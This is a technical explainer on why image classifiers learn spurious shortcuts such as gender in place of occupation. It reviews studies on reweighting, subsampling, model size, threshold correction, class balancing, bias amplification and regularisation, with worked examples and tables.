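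Later in training, according to Yang and colleagues, the ratio of noise (how much a feature varies from image to image) to signal (how strong the feature is) matters most. If this ratio is much lower for gender than for the signs of occupation, the network's output on the large groups will depend almost entirely on gender.

More data can change the outcome, but only if some of it conflicts with the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to sending the labels in as few bits as possible. The message has to describe the rule and then correct the rule's mistakes. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the message only if it avoids enough corrections. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features much as this theory predicts.

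In the partial set, the gender rule mislabels 2% of the images, and correcting these errors takes about 0.14 bits per image, or 141 bits for all 1,000. A perfect occupation rule needs no corrections, so its total description is shorter if the rule itself takes less than 141 bits more to describe than the gender rule. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, this limit rises to about 1,410 bits. In the complete set, the gender rule makes no errors, so the limit is zero however many images the builder adds.

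### Which shortcuts a network took from breast scans

These experiments suggest that a network will not learn to use every attribute that happens to match the label. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) tested this on real magnetic resonance images in *SpurBreast*. The task was to tell image slices with a breast tumour from slices without one. For each of several attributes, they chose training images in which the attribute matched the label perfectly. In the ethnicity version, all slices with tumours came from Caucasian patients and all slices without tumours came from Asian patients.

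They trained two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on each version. The validation images had the same pairing as the training images, while the test images came from randomly chosen patients. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ResNet-50 first in each cell.

| Attribute that matches the label in training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (smallest random sample) | 71 / 75 | 77 / 79 |
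| Type of surgery | 70 / 75 | 74 / 77 |
| Ethnicity | 85 / 81 | 72 / 71 |
| Menopausal status | 85 / 71 | 71 / 69 |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99 / 99 | 52 / 55 |
| Image upright or upside down | 100 / 100 | 52 / 52 |

With each of the last two attributes in the table, both networks relied almost entirely on the shortcut. They were almost perfect on the validation images and close to guessing on the test images, and Won and colleagues got the same result in ten repeats with different patients. The first three attributes lowered scores by at most ten points compared with the random sample. Some of that drop may come from having less training data rather than from shortcuts, since the ethnicity version had about 5,000 training images and the random sample about 6,500.

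Anyone can see that an image is upside down, but Won and colleagues say that people cannot tell scans made with magnets of different strengths apart by eye. Someone building a classifier therefore can't judge how available an attribute is to a network by looking at the images.

### What this suggests about gender

Several cues in an image can help predict its gender label. When Meister and colleagues trained networks to predict the gender labels in COCO, the AUC was 93.4% with the full image, 74.8% with only a white silhouette of the person, and 64.8% with only 17 points marking the body's position. Using only a list of the objects in the picture gave an AUC of 75.4%.

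Many weak cues can add up to a strong one. If the two-input example had 100 gender inputs instead of one, each a fifth as strong as the occupation input, their squared strengths would sum to 100 × 0.04 = 4. Together they would have the same effect as one input with $k = 2$, and the model would get every conflicting image wrong. Real cues are often mistaken and overlap with one another, so their total would be lower.

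A good objection to this argument is that Shah and colleagues' 249 complex features had no influence next to one simple feature, so a large number of cues helps only if the network can use each one with a simple rule. Some gender cues probably qualify, such as hair length or body outline, but others may need the network to combine several details of a face.

How easily a network can learn the visual cues to occupation depends on the photographs. A white coat fills much of the picture with one plain colour, which should make it easy to learn. If most of the doctors wear white coats and most of the nurses wear blue scrubs, the network may well rely on clothing. If everyone wears the same scrubs, the best sign of occupation might be a name badge a few pixels wide, so gender is likely to be the easier rule to learn.

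The evidence on real nurses and doctors falls between these extremes. Across the four groups, Tong and Kagal's network trained on completely correlated data scored 8.2 points below the one trained on balanced data. That loss is close to the loss from ethnicity in the breast scans and much smaller than the collapse the magnet caused.

A builder can get a rough forecast by training the same network on each attribute separately and comparing how quickly it learns them, or by comparing the smallest network that can learn each one. The gender test can use any photographs with gender labels and a mix of occupations. The occupation test needs images in which gender doesn't predict occupation, such as female doctors alongside female nurses. The complete set has no such images, so they have to come from somewhere else.

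## Why a larger model can be harder to correct

The partial set holds 20 images that contradict the gender rule, but they are only 2% of the images that standard training averages over. An obvious correction is to make them count for more. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of the training images that belong to the same group $g$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{rw}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

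A female doctor gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and a male doctor a weight of 1/0.49, or about 2. One conflicting image then counts as much as 49 ordinary ones, and all four groups contribute equally to the loss. In standard training, a network that detects only gender and gives the matching label a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.098. When the four groups count equally, its average loss rises to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 3.91, or about 1.97, which is much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels a probability of 0.5 on every image.

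Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that reweighting worked fairly well in small models but failed in overparameterised ones, meaning models large enough to fit every training label exactly. This is surprising because large models can fit more complicated rules, so they might be expected to benefit most from reweighting.

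### Two experiments on model size

In the first experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-10, a shallower version of ResNet-50, on the hair-colour task from CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. Width determines how many features each layer computes.

For Waterbirds they used a simpler model. A pretrained ResNet-18, which they kept fixed, turned each picture into a list of numbers. They multiplied this list by a random matrix, set the negative results to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Each row of the matrix produces one "random feature", and the number of rows, from 1 to 10,000, sets the model's size.

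Both experiments used group reweighting. The table compares the model that had the lowest worst-group test error with the models that fitted every training image.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1, the smallest | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large enough to fit every image | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
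| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit every image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone choosing by average error alone would pick a large model. The worst-group figures for CelebA varied from one pass through the data to the next, and Sagawa and colleagues averaged the last ten passes. This variation is too small to explain a difference of more than 34 points.

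The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds over land, the smallest group in each dataset. They had labelled every training image in these groups correctly, so they must have relied on details that do not carry over to new images. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising. For example, a network might recognise one blond man by the pattern on his tie, which would not help it classify other blond men.

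The small models learned rules that worked reasonably well in all four groups. A large model could have learned the same rules and memorised only the images those rules misclassified. Its size allowed it to fit the training set without the core feature, but does not explain why it did so instead of learning those rules.

### Counting the images to memorise

A small model trained on the partial set with reweighting cannot memorise individual photographs, so it has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine how much each mistake adds to the loss. The gender rule is wrong about every female doctor and every male nurse, who carry half the total weight. An occupation rule that is wrong about a few people in each group has a much lower loss, so training favours it.

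A large model can reach zero training error in at least two ways. It can sort people by gender and memorise the female doctors and male nurses, or it can sort them by clothing and equipment and memorise the people for whom these suggest the wrong job. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours whichever solution requires memorising fewer images.

Suppose there are 3,000 training images, gender is always clear, and the signs of occupation are misleading in 15.9% of them, or about 476.

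| Conflicting images | To memorise with the gender rule | To memorise with the occupation rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 476 | Gender |
| 300 | 300 | 476 | Gender |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 476 | Occupation |

The count is only an illustration, because a real model can mix the two rules and some images are harder to memorise than others. It does suggest that in the partial set, where only 20 of the 1,000 images conflict with the gender rule, the occupation rule requires less memorising only if it gives the wrong label for fewer than 20 images. In the complete set, the gender rule has no exceptions to memorise, and there are no conflicting images to reweight.

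The 15.9% comes from a simulation that Sagawa and colleagues ran to test their hypothesis. They gave each of 3,000 artificial examples 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 of the spurious attribute. Each measurement was +1 or −1 plus random noise. The noise had a variance of 100 for the label and 1 for the attribute. The average of the 100 label measurements has a standard deviation of 1, so it falls on the wrong side of zero 15.9% of the time. The average of the attribute measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it practically never does.

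With 10% conflicting examples, the results looked like those from the photographs. The best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Sagawa and colleagues then changed one property of the data at a time:

- When they replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, a large model had the best worst-group error. Memorising is therefore not harmful in itself, only when it lets the model keep a shortcut.
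- When half the examples conflicted, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. As the share of conflicting examples fell, greater size did more harm.
- When they made the spurious attribute noisier, size did less harm. Small models came out ahead only if the noise variance of the core feature was at least about as large as that of the spurious one.

These results fit the hypothesis well. Each change that made the shortcut harder to use, or the core feature relatively easier to use, made large models safer.

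### Why the weights drop out

A weight of 100 on each female doctor cannot stop a large model from using gender. The explanation starts with Soudry and colleagues' result that gradient descent, on data a linear model can fit perfectly, leads to the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest model weights that give every image a margin of at least 1. The model weights multiply the model's inputs and are separate from the weights on the images. Only the images closest to the boundary between the classes affect the solution.

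The weight given to each image does not appear in that problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an image a weight of 49 is the same as putting 49 copies of it in the training set. The 49 copies require the same margin as one copy, so the solution does not change. They credit the general proof, which also covers weights that are not whole numbers, to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

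The loss function shows how the effect fades. Once an image has a large margin $m$, its cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying that by 49 gives

$$49\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 49)} \approx e^{-(m - 3.9)}.$$

The extra weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 3.9 from the margin. When margins are around 4, training has to increase the margins of the conflicting images substantially to make up for this. But the model can always lower its loss by increasing all its margins, and when they reach 400, a difference of 3.9 hardly matters. A small model that cannot classify every image correctly never reaches such large margins, so the extra weight keeps its effect.

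The maximum-margin solution does not always use the shortcut. In the two-input example, gender is twice as strong as occupation. If a conflicting image is added, the smallest weights that give both kinds of image a margin of 1 are (1, 0), which ignore gender. Gender becomes useful again when the model has other inputs that let it memorise the exceptions.

### What memorising costs

Sagawa and colleagues proved the argument for a linear model with three kinds of input: one core feature, one spurious feature, and a large number $N$ of noise inputs that carry no information about the label. With enough noise inputs, each image has a nearly unique noise pattern. Memorising an image can then be defined exactly as putting weight on its pattern, which changes that image's score without much effect on any other.

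Let $\sigma^2$ be the squared length of an image's noise pattern. Raising the image's margin by $s$ in this way adds $s^2/\sigma^2$ to the sum of the squared weights, which the maximum-margin solution keeps as small as possible. Now suppose the model puts a weight of 1 on gender and none on occupation, and gender has no noise. Ordinary images have a margin of 1, as required. Conflicting images have a margin of −1, so the model has to raise each of them by 2, and the total is

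$$\lVert w_{\text{gender}} \rVert^2 \approx 1 + \frac{4\, n_{\text{conflicting}}}{\sigma^2}.$$

A model that uses gender has to memorize only the images that conflict with the shortcut, so the amount of memorization grows with the number of those images. Sagawa and colleagues show that if the model uses occupation instead, the amount grows with the size of the whole training set, because a noisy core feature leaves a fixed share of all images short of the required margin. Using gender therefore takes less memorization when conflicting images are rare enough.

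We can also use this calculation to check the rough count, which treated all memorised images as equally hard to fit. If the core feature points to the wrong label in 15.9% of images and each rule uses its best weight, the two rules are equally hard to fit when about 13% of the images conflict. The rough count put that point at 15.9%, which is fairly close.

Their Theorem 1 covers every model of this kind, including those that mix the two features. It states that a model with enough noise inputs will, with high probability, have a worst-group error of at least two thirds under these conditions:

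- At least 2,000 of every 2,001 training images follow the pattern, and at least 100 images conflict with it.
- The core feature is noisy enough to mislead in at least 15.9% of images.
- The spurious feature has very little noise. With 200,000 ordinary images, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.06.
- The noise patterns are short enough, relative to the number of ordinary images, to make memorising expensive ($\sigma^2$ is at most the number of ordinary images divided by 360,000).

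An error of two thirds is worse than guessing, and reweighting would not reduce it, because the theorem is about the maximum-margin solution, which reweighting does not change. The second half of the theorem covers a model without the noise inputs, which can no longer memorise. Reweighting then brings the worst-group error below one quarter if the training set is large enough, when one image in 2,001 is conflicting, the core feature points to the wrong label 15.9% of the time and the spurious feature has no noise. In this case, the weights that minimise the reweighted loss give the spurious feature no weight.

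The theorem requires an extreme imbalance of 2,000 ordinary images for each conflicting one, whereas the partial set has 49. It proves that model size can cause this failure, but the evidence that this happens with more common proportions comes from the simulations and the two image datasets.

Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed the core feature was noisier than the spurious one. A core feature might instead be very accurate but need a complicated rule, and a model might fail to learn it for that reason. Shah and colleagues found that networks used a simple feature and ignored complex ones that were perfectly accurate, which suggests that this is a realistic possibility.

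### When the weights still have an effect

Training approaches the limit in Soudry and colleagues' result very slowly, with the remaining distance after $t$ steps typically shrinking only in proportion to $1/\log t$. A builder who stops training at an ordinary point needs an experiment to find out whether the effect of the weights has worn off by then.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that relationship had disappeared. On average, 82% of the networks with the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% agreement among networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random seed. *Understand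 the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that the effect of weighting fades during training on cats and dogs.

The effect of the weights can last long enough to matter, though. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four passes, but when Byrd and Lipton did it, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Some effect remained after 1,000 passes in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals between layers. Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA networks used batch normalisation and trained for 50 passes, so the maximum-margin argument may explain their failure less completely than it explains the Waterbirds results.

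In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show what reweighting does early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With standard training, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40 but could not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The experiment used rare classes rather than rare groups within a class, but its results suggest why stopping early can preserve the benefit of reweighting.

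Strong regularisation can do the same. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which stops the model from increasing its margins indefinitely. In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the groups when training ResNet-50, and chose the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% when they tuned standard training in the same way. Reweighting can therefore correct a large network if the builder prevents the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

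The penalty has to be strong enough to cause training mistakes. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear models and very wide networks, a weaker penalty leaves the final model close to the result of standard training. The paper proves the same for methods that change the example weights during training, provided those weights eventually settle. These methods include group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. In a small demonstration with six handwritten digits, standard training, reweighting and group DRO all ended with the same linear model.

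Strong regularisation did not always remove the disadvantage of larger models. When Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger penalty in the 2020 experiments, the large reweighted models had lower worst-group error but higher average error. A small model was still best on CelebA, while larger models now seemed to do better on Waterbirds.

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss function causes the problem, not the size of the model. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, so weighting an example has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from its margin. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/m^{\alpha}$, where $m$ is the margin and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With this loss, the weights still affect the solution however large the margins become. In their experiments, which included CelebA, the new loss consistently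 beat reweighted cross-entropy, by up to 9% in test accuracy. This is good evidence that a large model can be corrected, but reweighting cross-entropy and training for a long time is a poor way to do it.

### Discarding images instead of reweighting them

Subsampling also makes the groups count equally, but by randomly removing images from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In CelebA that leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of the 162,770 training images, or 3.4%. In Waterbirds it leaves 224 of 4,795.

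Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling worked better than reweighting, even though it seems wasteful. After subsampling, both average and worst-group error fell as the models grew. The table gives the test errors on CelebA.

| Training method | Model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, all images | Small | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling, 3.4% of the images | Large | 11.1% | 15.1% |

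The rough count shows why reweighting and subsampling differ. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 images conflict with the pattern, 150 in each of the two small groups. Reweighting keeps all 3,000 images, so the model still has to memorise 300 images if it uses the gender rule and 476 if it uses the occupation rule. Subsampling keeps 150 images per group, or 600 in total. The gender rule still has 300 exceptions, but the occupation rule now fails on only about 95 images, so it requires less memorisation.

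Byrd and Lipton had found a similar difference between the methods. Removing images from one class changed their network's predictions, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

Subsampling lowers average accuracy. The subsampled CelebA model had an average error of 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best model from standard training on all the images. A builder has to decide whether the gain in the worst group justifies the higher average error.

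The size of the smallest group is a more serious limit. Subsampling the partial set would leave 40 images, ten per group. Occupation would then be the rule with fewer exceptions, but a network could hardly learn to recognise it from so few examples. Waterbirds had only 224 images left after subsampling, but its model started from features that a pretrained network had learned. Subsampling can't be used on the complete set, because the smallest groups are empty.

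It may also be hard to do much better than subsampling with the same images. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can outperform subsampling, unless the groups overlap a great deal or the algorithm uses extra knowledge about how the data will change. The limit comes from the number of images in the small groups, so for someone with the partial set, another 20 images of female doctors and male nurses would probably help more than another 1,000 of male doctors.

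### Standard training fails at every size

Small models had an advantage in these experiments only with reweighting, so the results don't show that a small network is safer in general. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with standard training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width. On Waterbirds it was about 44%, and in the simulation it stayed above 48%.

A small model cannot memorise the conflicting images, but in standard training on the partial set it can still reach 98% accuracy by using gender and getting 20 images wrong. Limiting what a network can fit may even lower accuracy on such images. In the 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues applied a strong L2 penalty to ResNet-50 without reweighting. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% because the network no longer fitted the rare training images it had previously memorised.

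Reweighting did little for the large models on Waterbirds, whose best worst-group error was 42.4% with it and about 44% without. The large models lost the benefit of this correction, so the study gives no reason to choose a smaller network for the complete set, which has no conflicting images to reweight.

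## When larger models are no harder to correct

In Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments, larger models did worse on the rare groups when the researchers reweighted the groups and trained until the model fitted every training image. A builder without gender labels can't reweight the groups, and will usually fine-tune a pretrained network with standard training. Later studies tested that approach, as well as correcting the model after training and balancing only the labels. In several of these studies larger models did no worse on the rare groups, and in some they did better.

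### Larger models under standard training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, fine-tuned pretrained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and several sizes of two other convolutional networks, VGG and MobileNet. They also trained ResNets of different depths and widths from random starting parameters. They trained each network until it classified all or nearly all of its training images correctly.

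Among the pretrained networks, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell steadily as size increased. ResNet-152's error was about 18% lower than ResNet-18's, but Pham and colleagues do not specify whether that means percentage points or a share of the smaller network's error. For example, if ResNet-18's error were 60%, ResNet-152's would be about 42% under the first reading and 49% under the second.

Model size made no clear difference on CelebA, either for hair colour or for a second task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious attribute. It also made no difference on any of the image datasets when the networks started from random parameters. Larger models never did worse, but they did better on only one of the image datasets, and only with pretraining.

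One plausible reason is that a larger pretrained network already has better features for recognising birds, which makes the core feature more available. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so this may help more on Waterbirds than on a task about hair. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used the same training settings for every size within a series, so part of the trend could be due to those settings suiting the larger networks better.

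Even where larger models helped, accuracy on the rare groups was low. Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA for standard training, compared with 84.6% and 88.3% for group DRO in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. They recommend group DRO when group labels are available and a larger pretrained model when they aren't.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a network. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares a wide range of networks and pretraining methods. On Waterbirds, many of the networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% after standard training, and among these, worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy.

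### Correcting the scores after training

A large network that labels female doctors as nurses may still have learned features that distinguish doctors from nurses. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, found that standard training left the groups reasonably well separated in the network's features. They traced the bias to the final layer, which turns those features into a score, and found that the rare groups' scores were shifted in a consistent direction.

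The two-input model from earlier has such a shift. Its gender signal was twice as strong as its occupation signal, and training gave the weights (0.2, 0.4). The model predicts "doctor" for any score above zero. Using a threshold of +0.8 for men and −0.8 for women instead would undo the shift.

| Group | Score | One threshold at 0 | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | +1.0 | doctor | doctor |
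| Female doctors | −0.6 | nurse (wrong) | doctor |
| Male nurses | +0.6 | doctor (wrong) | nurse |
| Female nurses | −1.0 | nurse | nurse |

Both columns use the same weights. Gender contributes 0.8 to the size of every score, but the separate thresholds cancel that contribution, so the label depends only on occupation.

Menon and colleagues tested this threshold correction and a second method, which keeps the network's features fixed and retrains only the final layer. Both were competitive with methods that change how the network is trained. After correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. This is good evidence that a large network can fail on rare groups even when it has learned the core feature.

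Separate thresholds are awkward for classifying nurses and doctors because the classifier needs a gender label for every new photograph and openly applies a different standard to men and women. Retraining the final layer avoids this. Both methods need conflicting images. In the complete set, every woman is a nurse with a score of −1.0, so there is no basis for choosing a threshold between −1.0 and the unseen scores of female doctors. Neither method can restore information about occupation if the network's features contain none.

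### Balancing the labels

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, asked whether the effect of model size depends on how developers handle classes of unequal size. A class is all the images with one label, so balancing the classes requires no gender labels. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, and trained them long enough for overfitting to appear. They compared three balancing methods. Subsetting and upweighting apply subsampling and reweighting to classes instead of groups, and upsampling shows the network images from the smaller class more often.

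They also tested text models on two datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another, and the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never".

With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. Scaling raised this accuracy by up to 12% among models that fitted every training label and up to 40% among models that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues also reran Pham and colleagues' ResNet comparison with balanced classes. Balancing made the benefit of size much larger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size. Larger ResNets still did no better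 than smaller ones on CelebA, but larger ConvNeXt networks did.

A suitable method for one dataset can be a bad one for another. The reason is what each method does to the smallest group.

In CelebA, blond people are the smaller class, which includes the rare blond men. Upsampling repeats the same 1,387 images of blond men during training, and upweighting makes each one count more. With both methods, worst-group accuracy rose at first, then collapsed late in training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on those images and report that carefully tuned early stopping seems to reduce it. Subsetting worked better because it keeps every blond man and discards only people with dark hair. Based on the group counts, this raises blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the training set.

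Subsetting was harmful on Waterbirds, where one of the rare groups belongs to the larger class. Cutting the number of landbird images by a factor of 3.31 to match the number of waterbird images also cuts the number showing landbirds over water from 184 to about 56.

As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues suggest discarding only some of the larger class, then upsampling the smaller class to balance the two. On Waterbirds, reducing the imbalance to 2:1 before upsampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA, subsetting alone remained the best, at 74.1%.

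The partial set already has 500 doctors and 500 nurses, so none of these methods would change it. They would matter for a hospital collection with 500 doctors and 2,000 nurses. If 2% of each group went against the pattern, there would be 10 female doctors and 40 male nurses. Subsetting would leave about 10 of the male nurses. Upsampling would show each female doctor four times as often, and the model might memorise her.

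MultiNLI resembles the partial set more closely because its classes are also equal in size, and larger models did much better on it. But none of the text models was large enough to fit all of MultiNLI, whereas almost any modern network can fit 1,000 photographs. LaBonte and colleagues also warn that their findings probably do not apply when the correlation is complete.

### Bias amplification and model capacity

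Some researchers measure bias amplification, which is how far a model exaggerates the pattern in its data, instead of how well it does on the worst group. If 75% of the men in a test set are doctors and the classifier labels 85% of the men as doctors, it has amplified the pattern.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used a measure that averages this kind of difference over all combinations of group and label. For two labels and two genders, it simplifies to

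$$\text{BiasAmp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\hat{P}(\text{doctor} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{man})\big) + \big(\hat{P}(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman})\big)\Big].$$

$P$ is the share in the test set's true labels, and $\hat{P}$ is the share in the model's predictions. The model amplifies the pattern if the value is positive and dampens it if the value is negative. The table shows the formula's values for three rules on test sets that differ in the share of images that follow the pattern of male doctors and female nurses.

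| Rule | 75% follow the pattern | 98% (as in the partial set) | 100% (as in the complete set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | +0.25 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Occupation, always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation, right 95% of the time in every group | −0.025 | −0.048 | −0.050 |

The gender rule relies entirely on gender in all three columns, yet its amplification falls to zero. When every man in the test set is a doctor, a model cannot label more than 100% of the men as doctors, so it cannot amplify the correlation. A perfect occupation rule and a pure gender rule then both score zero. Even on the partial set, the largest possible score is 0.02, which a reader could easily take to mean that the classifier is nearly unbiased.

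Hall and colleagues' results matched this arithmetic at the extreme. They built two-class tasks from standard sets of small images and inverted some of the images, making inversion the spurious attribute. When inversion matched the label perfectly, amplification was zero for pictures of clothing and negative for the photographs in CIFAR-100. They suspect the negative result occurred because the network sometimes failed to detect the inversion.

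To test the effect of capacity, they started from a ResNet with 110 layers and changed one setting at a time. They varied depth from 8 to 110 layers, width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and weight decay, which sets the strength of the L2 penalty, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. They report results for data in which 70% to 90% of the images followed the pattern, with 20 models for each setting.

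In all three experiments, amplification was high in networks with little capacity, lowest at intermediate capacity, and higher again in networks with a lot. Hall and colleagues suggest that a low-capacity network can extract only the easy feature, which here is inversion. They suggest that a high-capacity network can extract both features and uses inversion to become more confident, which lowers its training loss. The second explanation fits their finding that overconfidence and amplification rose together among the larger networks, but they did not test either explanation directly.

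The setting with the least amplification differed from the most accurate one. Test accuracy kept rising with depth and width. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ and amplification was lowest at $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$, so a builder who tuned only for accuracy would choose a penalty about a third as strong as the one that minimises amplification.

Amplification depends on training length in a similar way. It was strongest early in training, when the network had learned to detect inversion but little else. It declined as accuracy on the conflicting images caught up, then rose slightly at the end. When Hall and colleagues made inversion the label and the object the spurious attribute, the network dampened the correlation early in training. In another experiment, they blended a picture that determined the label with one that determined the group. Amplification became positive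 only once the group picture was more visible. A small network is therefore a risk mainly if gender is easier to detect than occupation.

### What a penalty does to the shortcut

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculated how a penalty on the weights changes a model's reliance on a spurious feature. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class and allows an exact calculation.

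Their measure asks what would happen if each photograph kept its person's gender but took its signs of occupation from another photograph picked at random. If the model's output still tends to match the original label, gender must be responsible. Writing $f$ for the model, $s$ for the spurious feature, $\tilde{x}$ for the replaced core feature and $y$ for the original label, the measure is the covariance

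$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, y\big),$$

which is zero for a model that ignores gender.

The two-input model again makes the effect visible. Let both inputs have a variance of 1 and let occupation equal the label exactly. The correlation between the inputs is $\rho = 0.96$, as in the partial set. With plenty of data, minimising the squared error plus $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ gives

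$$w_1 = \frac{1 + \lambda - \rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \rho\, w_2.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on occupation | Weight on gender | $\mathcal{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without a penalty, the model uses only occupation. A moderate penalty discourages a single large weight, and because gender nearly duplicates occupation, the model can reduce the penalty by splitting the weight between them. A very strong penalty shrinks everything, including $\mathcal{C}$, but the model then predicts almost nothing.

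Some penalty is still useful because real labels are noisy and training data are limited. It lowers the error on ordinary test data by keeping the model from fitting the noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when training examples sufficiently outnumber inputs and the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the best penalty for ordinary test loss lies in the range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising. When the test data share the pattern, gender helps predict the label, so relying on it to some extent does not raise the test loss.

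Their proofs don't cover complete correlation, but the formulas above do. With $\rho = 1$ and a penalty approaching zero, both weights and $\mathcal{C}$ approach 0.5. Weakening the penalty can't remove the shortcut because occupation no longer predicts the label better than gender does in the data.

Bombari and Mondelli then considered a model with many more random features than training examples. They show that it behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, even if the builder sets none:

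$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\,\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $p$ the number of random features, and $2d$ the number of inputs. The ratio $\tilde{\mu}^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how far the model's activation function departs from a straight line. As the model grows, the second term disappears but the first does not change. A very wide model therefore keeps some of the spurious correlation even when trained without a penalty. Making the model wider does not remove this remaining correlation or add much to it. More training examples reduce it, unless the correlation is complete.

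Hall and colleagues and Bombari and Mondelli agree that tuning for ordinary accuracy leaves some bias, but they differ on how to change the penalty to reduce it. Hall and colleagues found the least amplification with a stronger penalty than the one that gave the best accuracy, while in Bombari and Mondelli's regression result a weaker penalty would reduce $\mathcal{C}$. Hall and colleagues studied deep networks and Bombari and Mondelli studied linear models, and they used different measures. A builder can't tell from theory whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty and has to try both.

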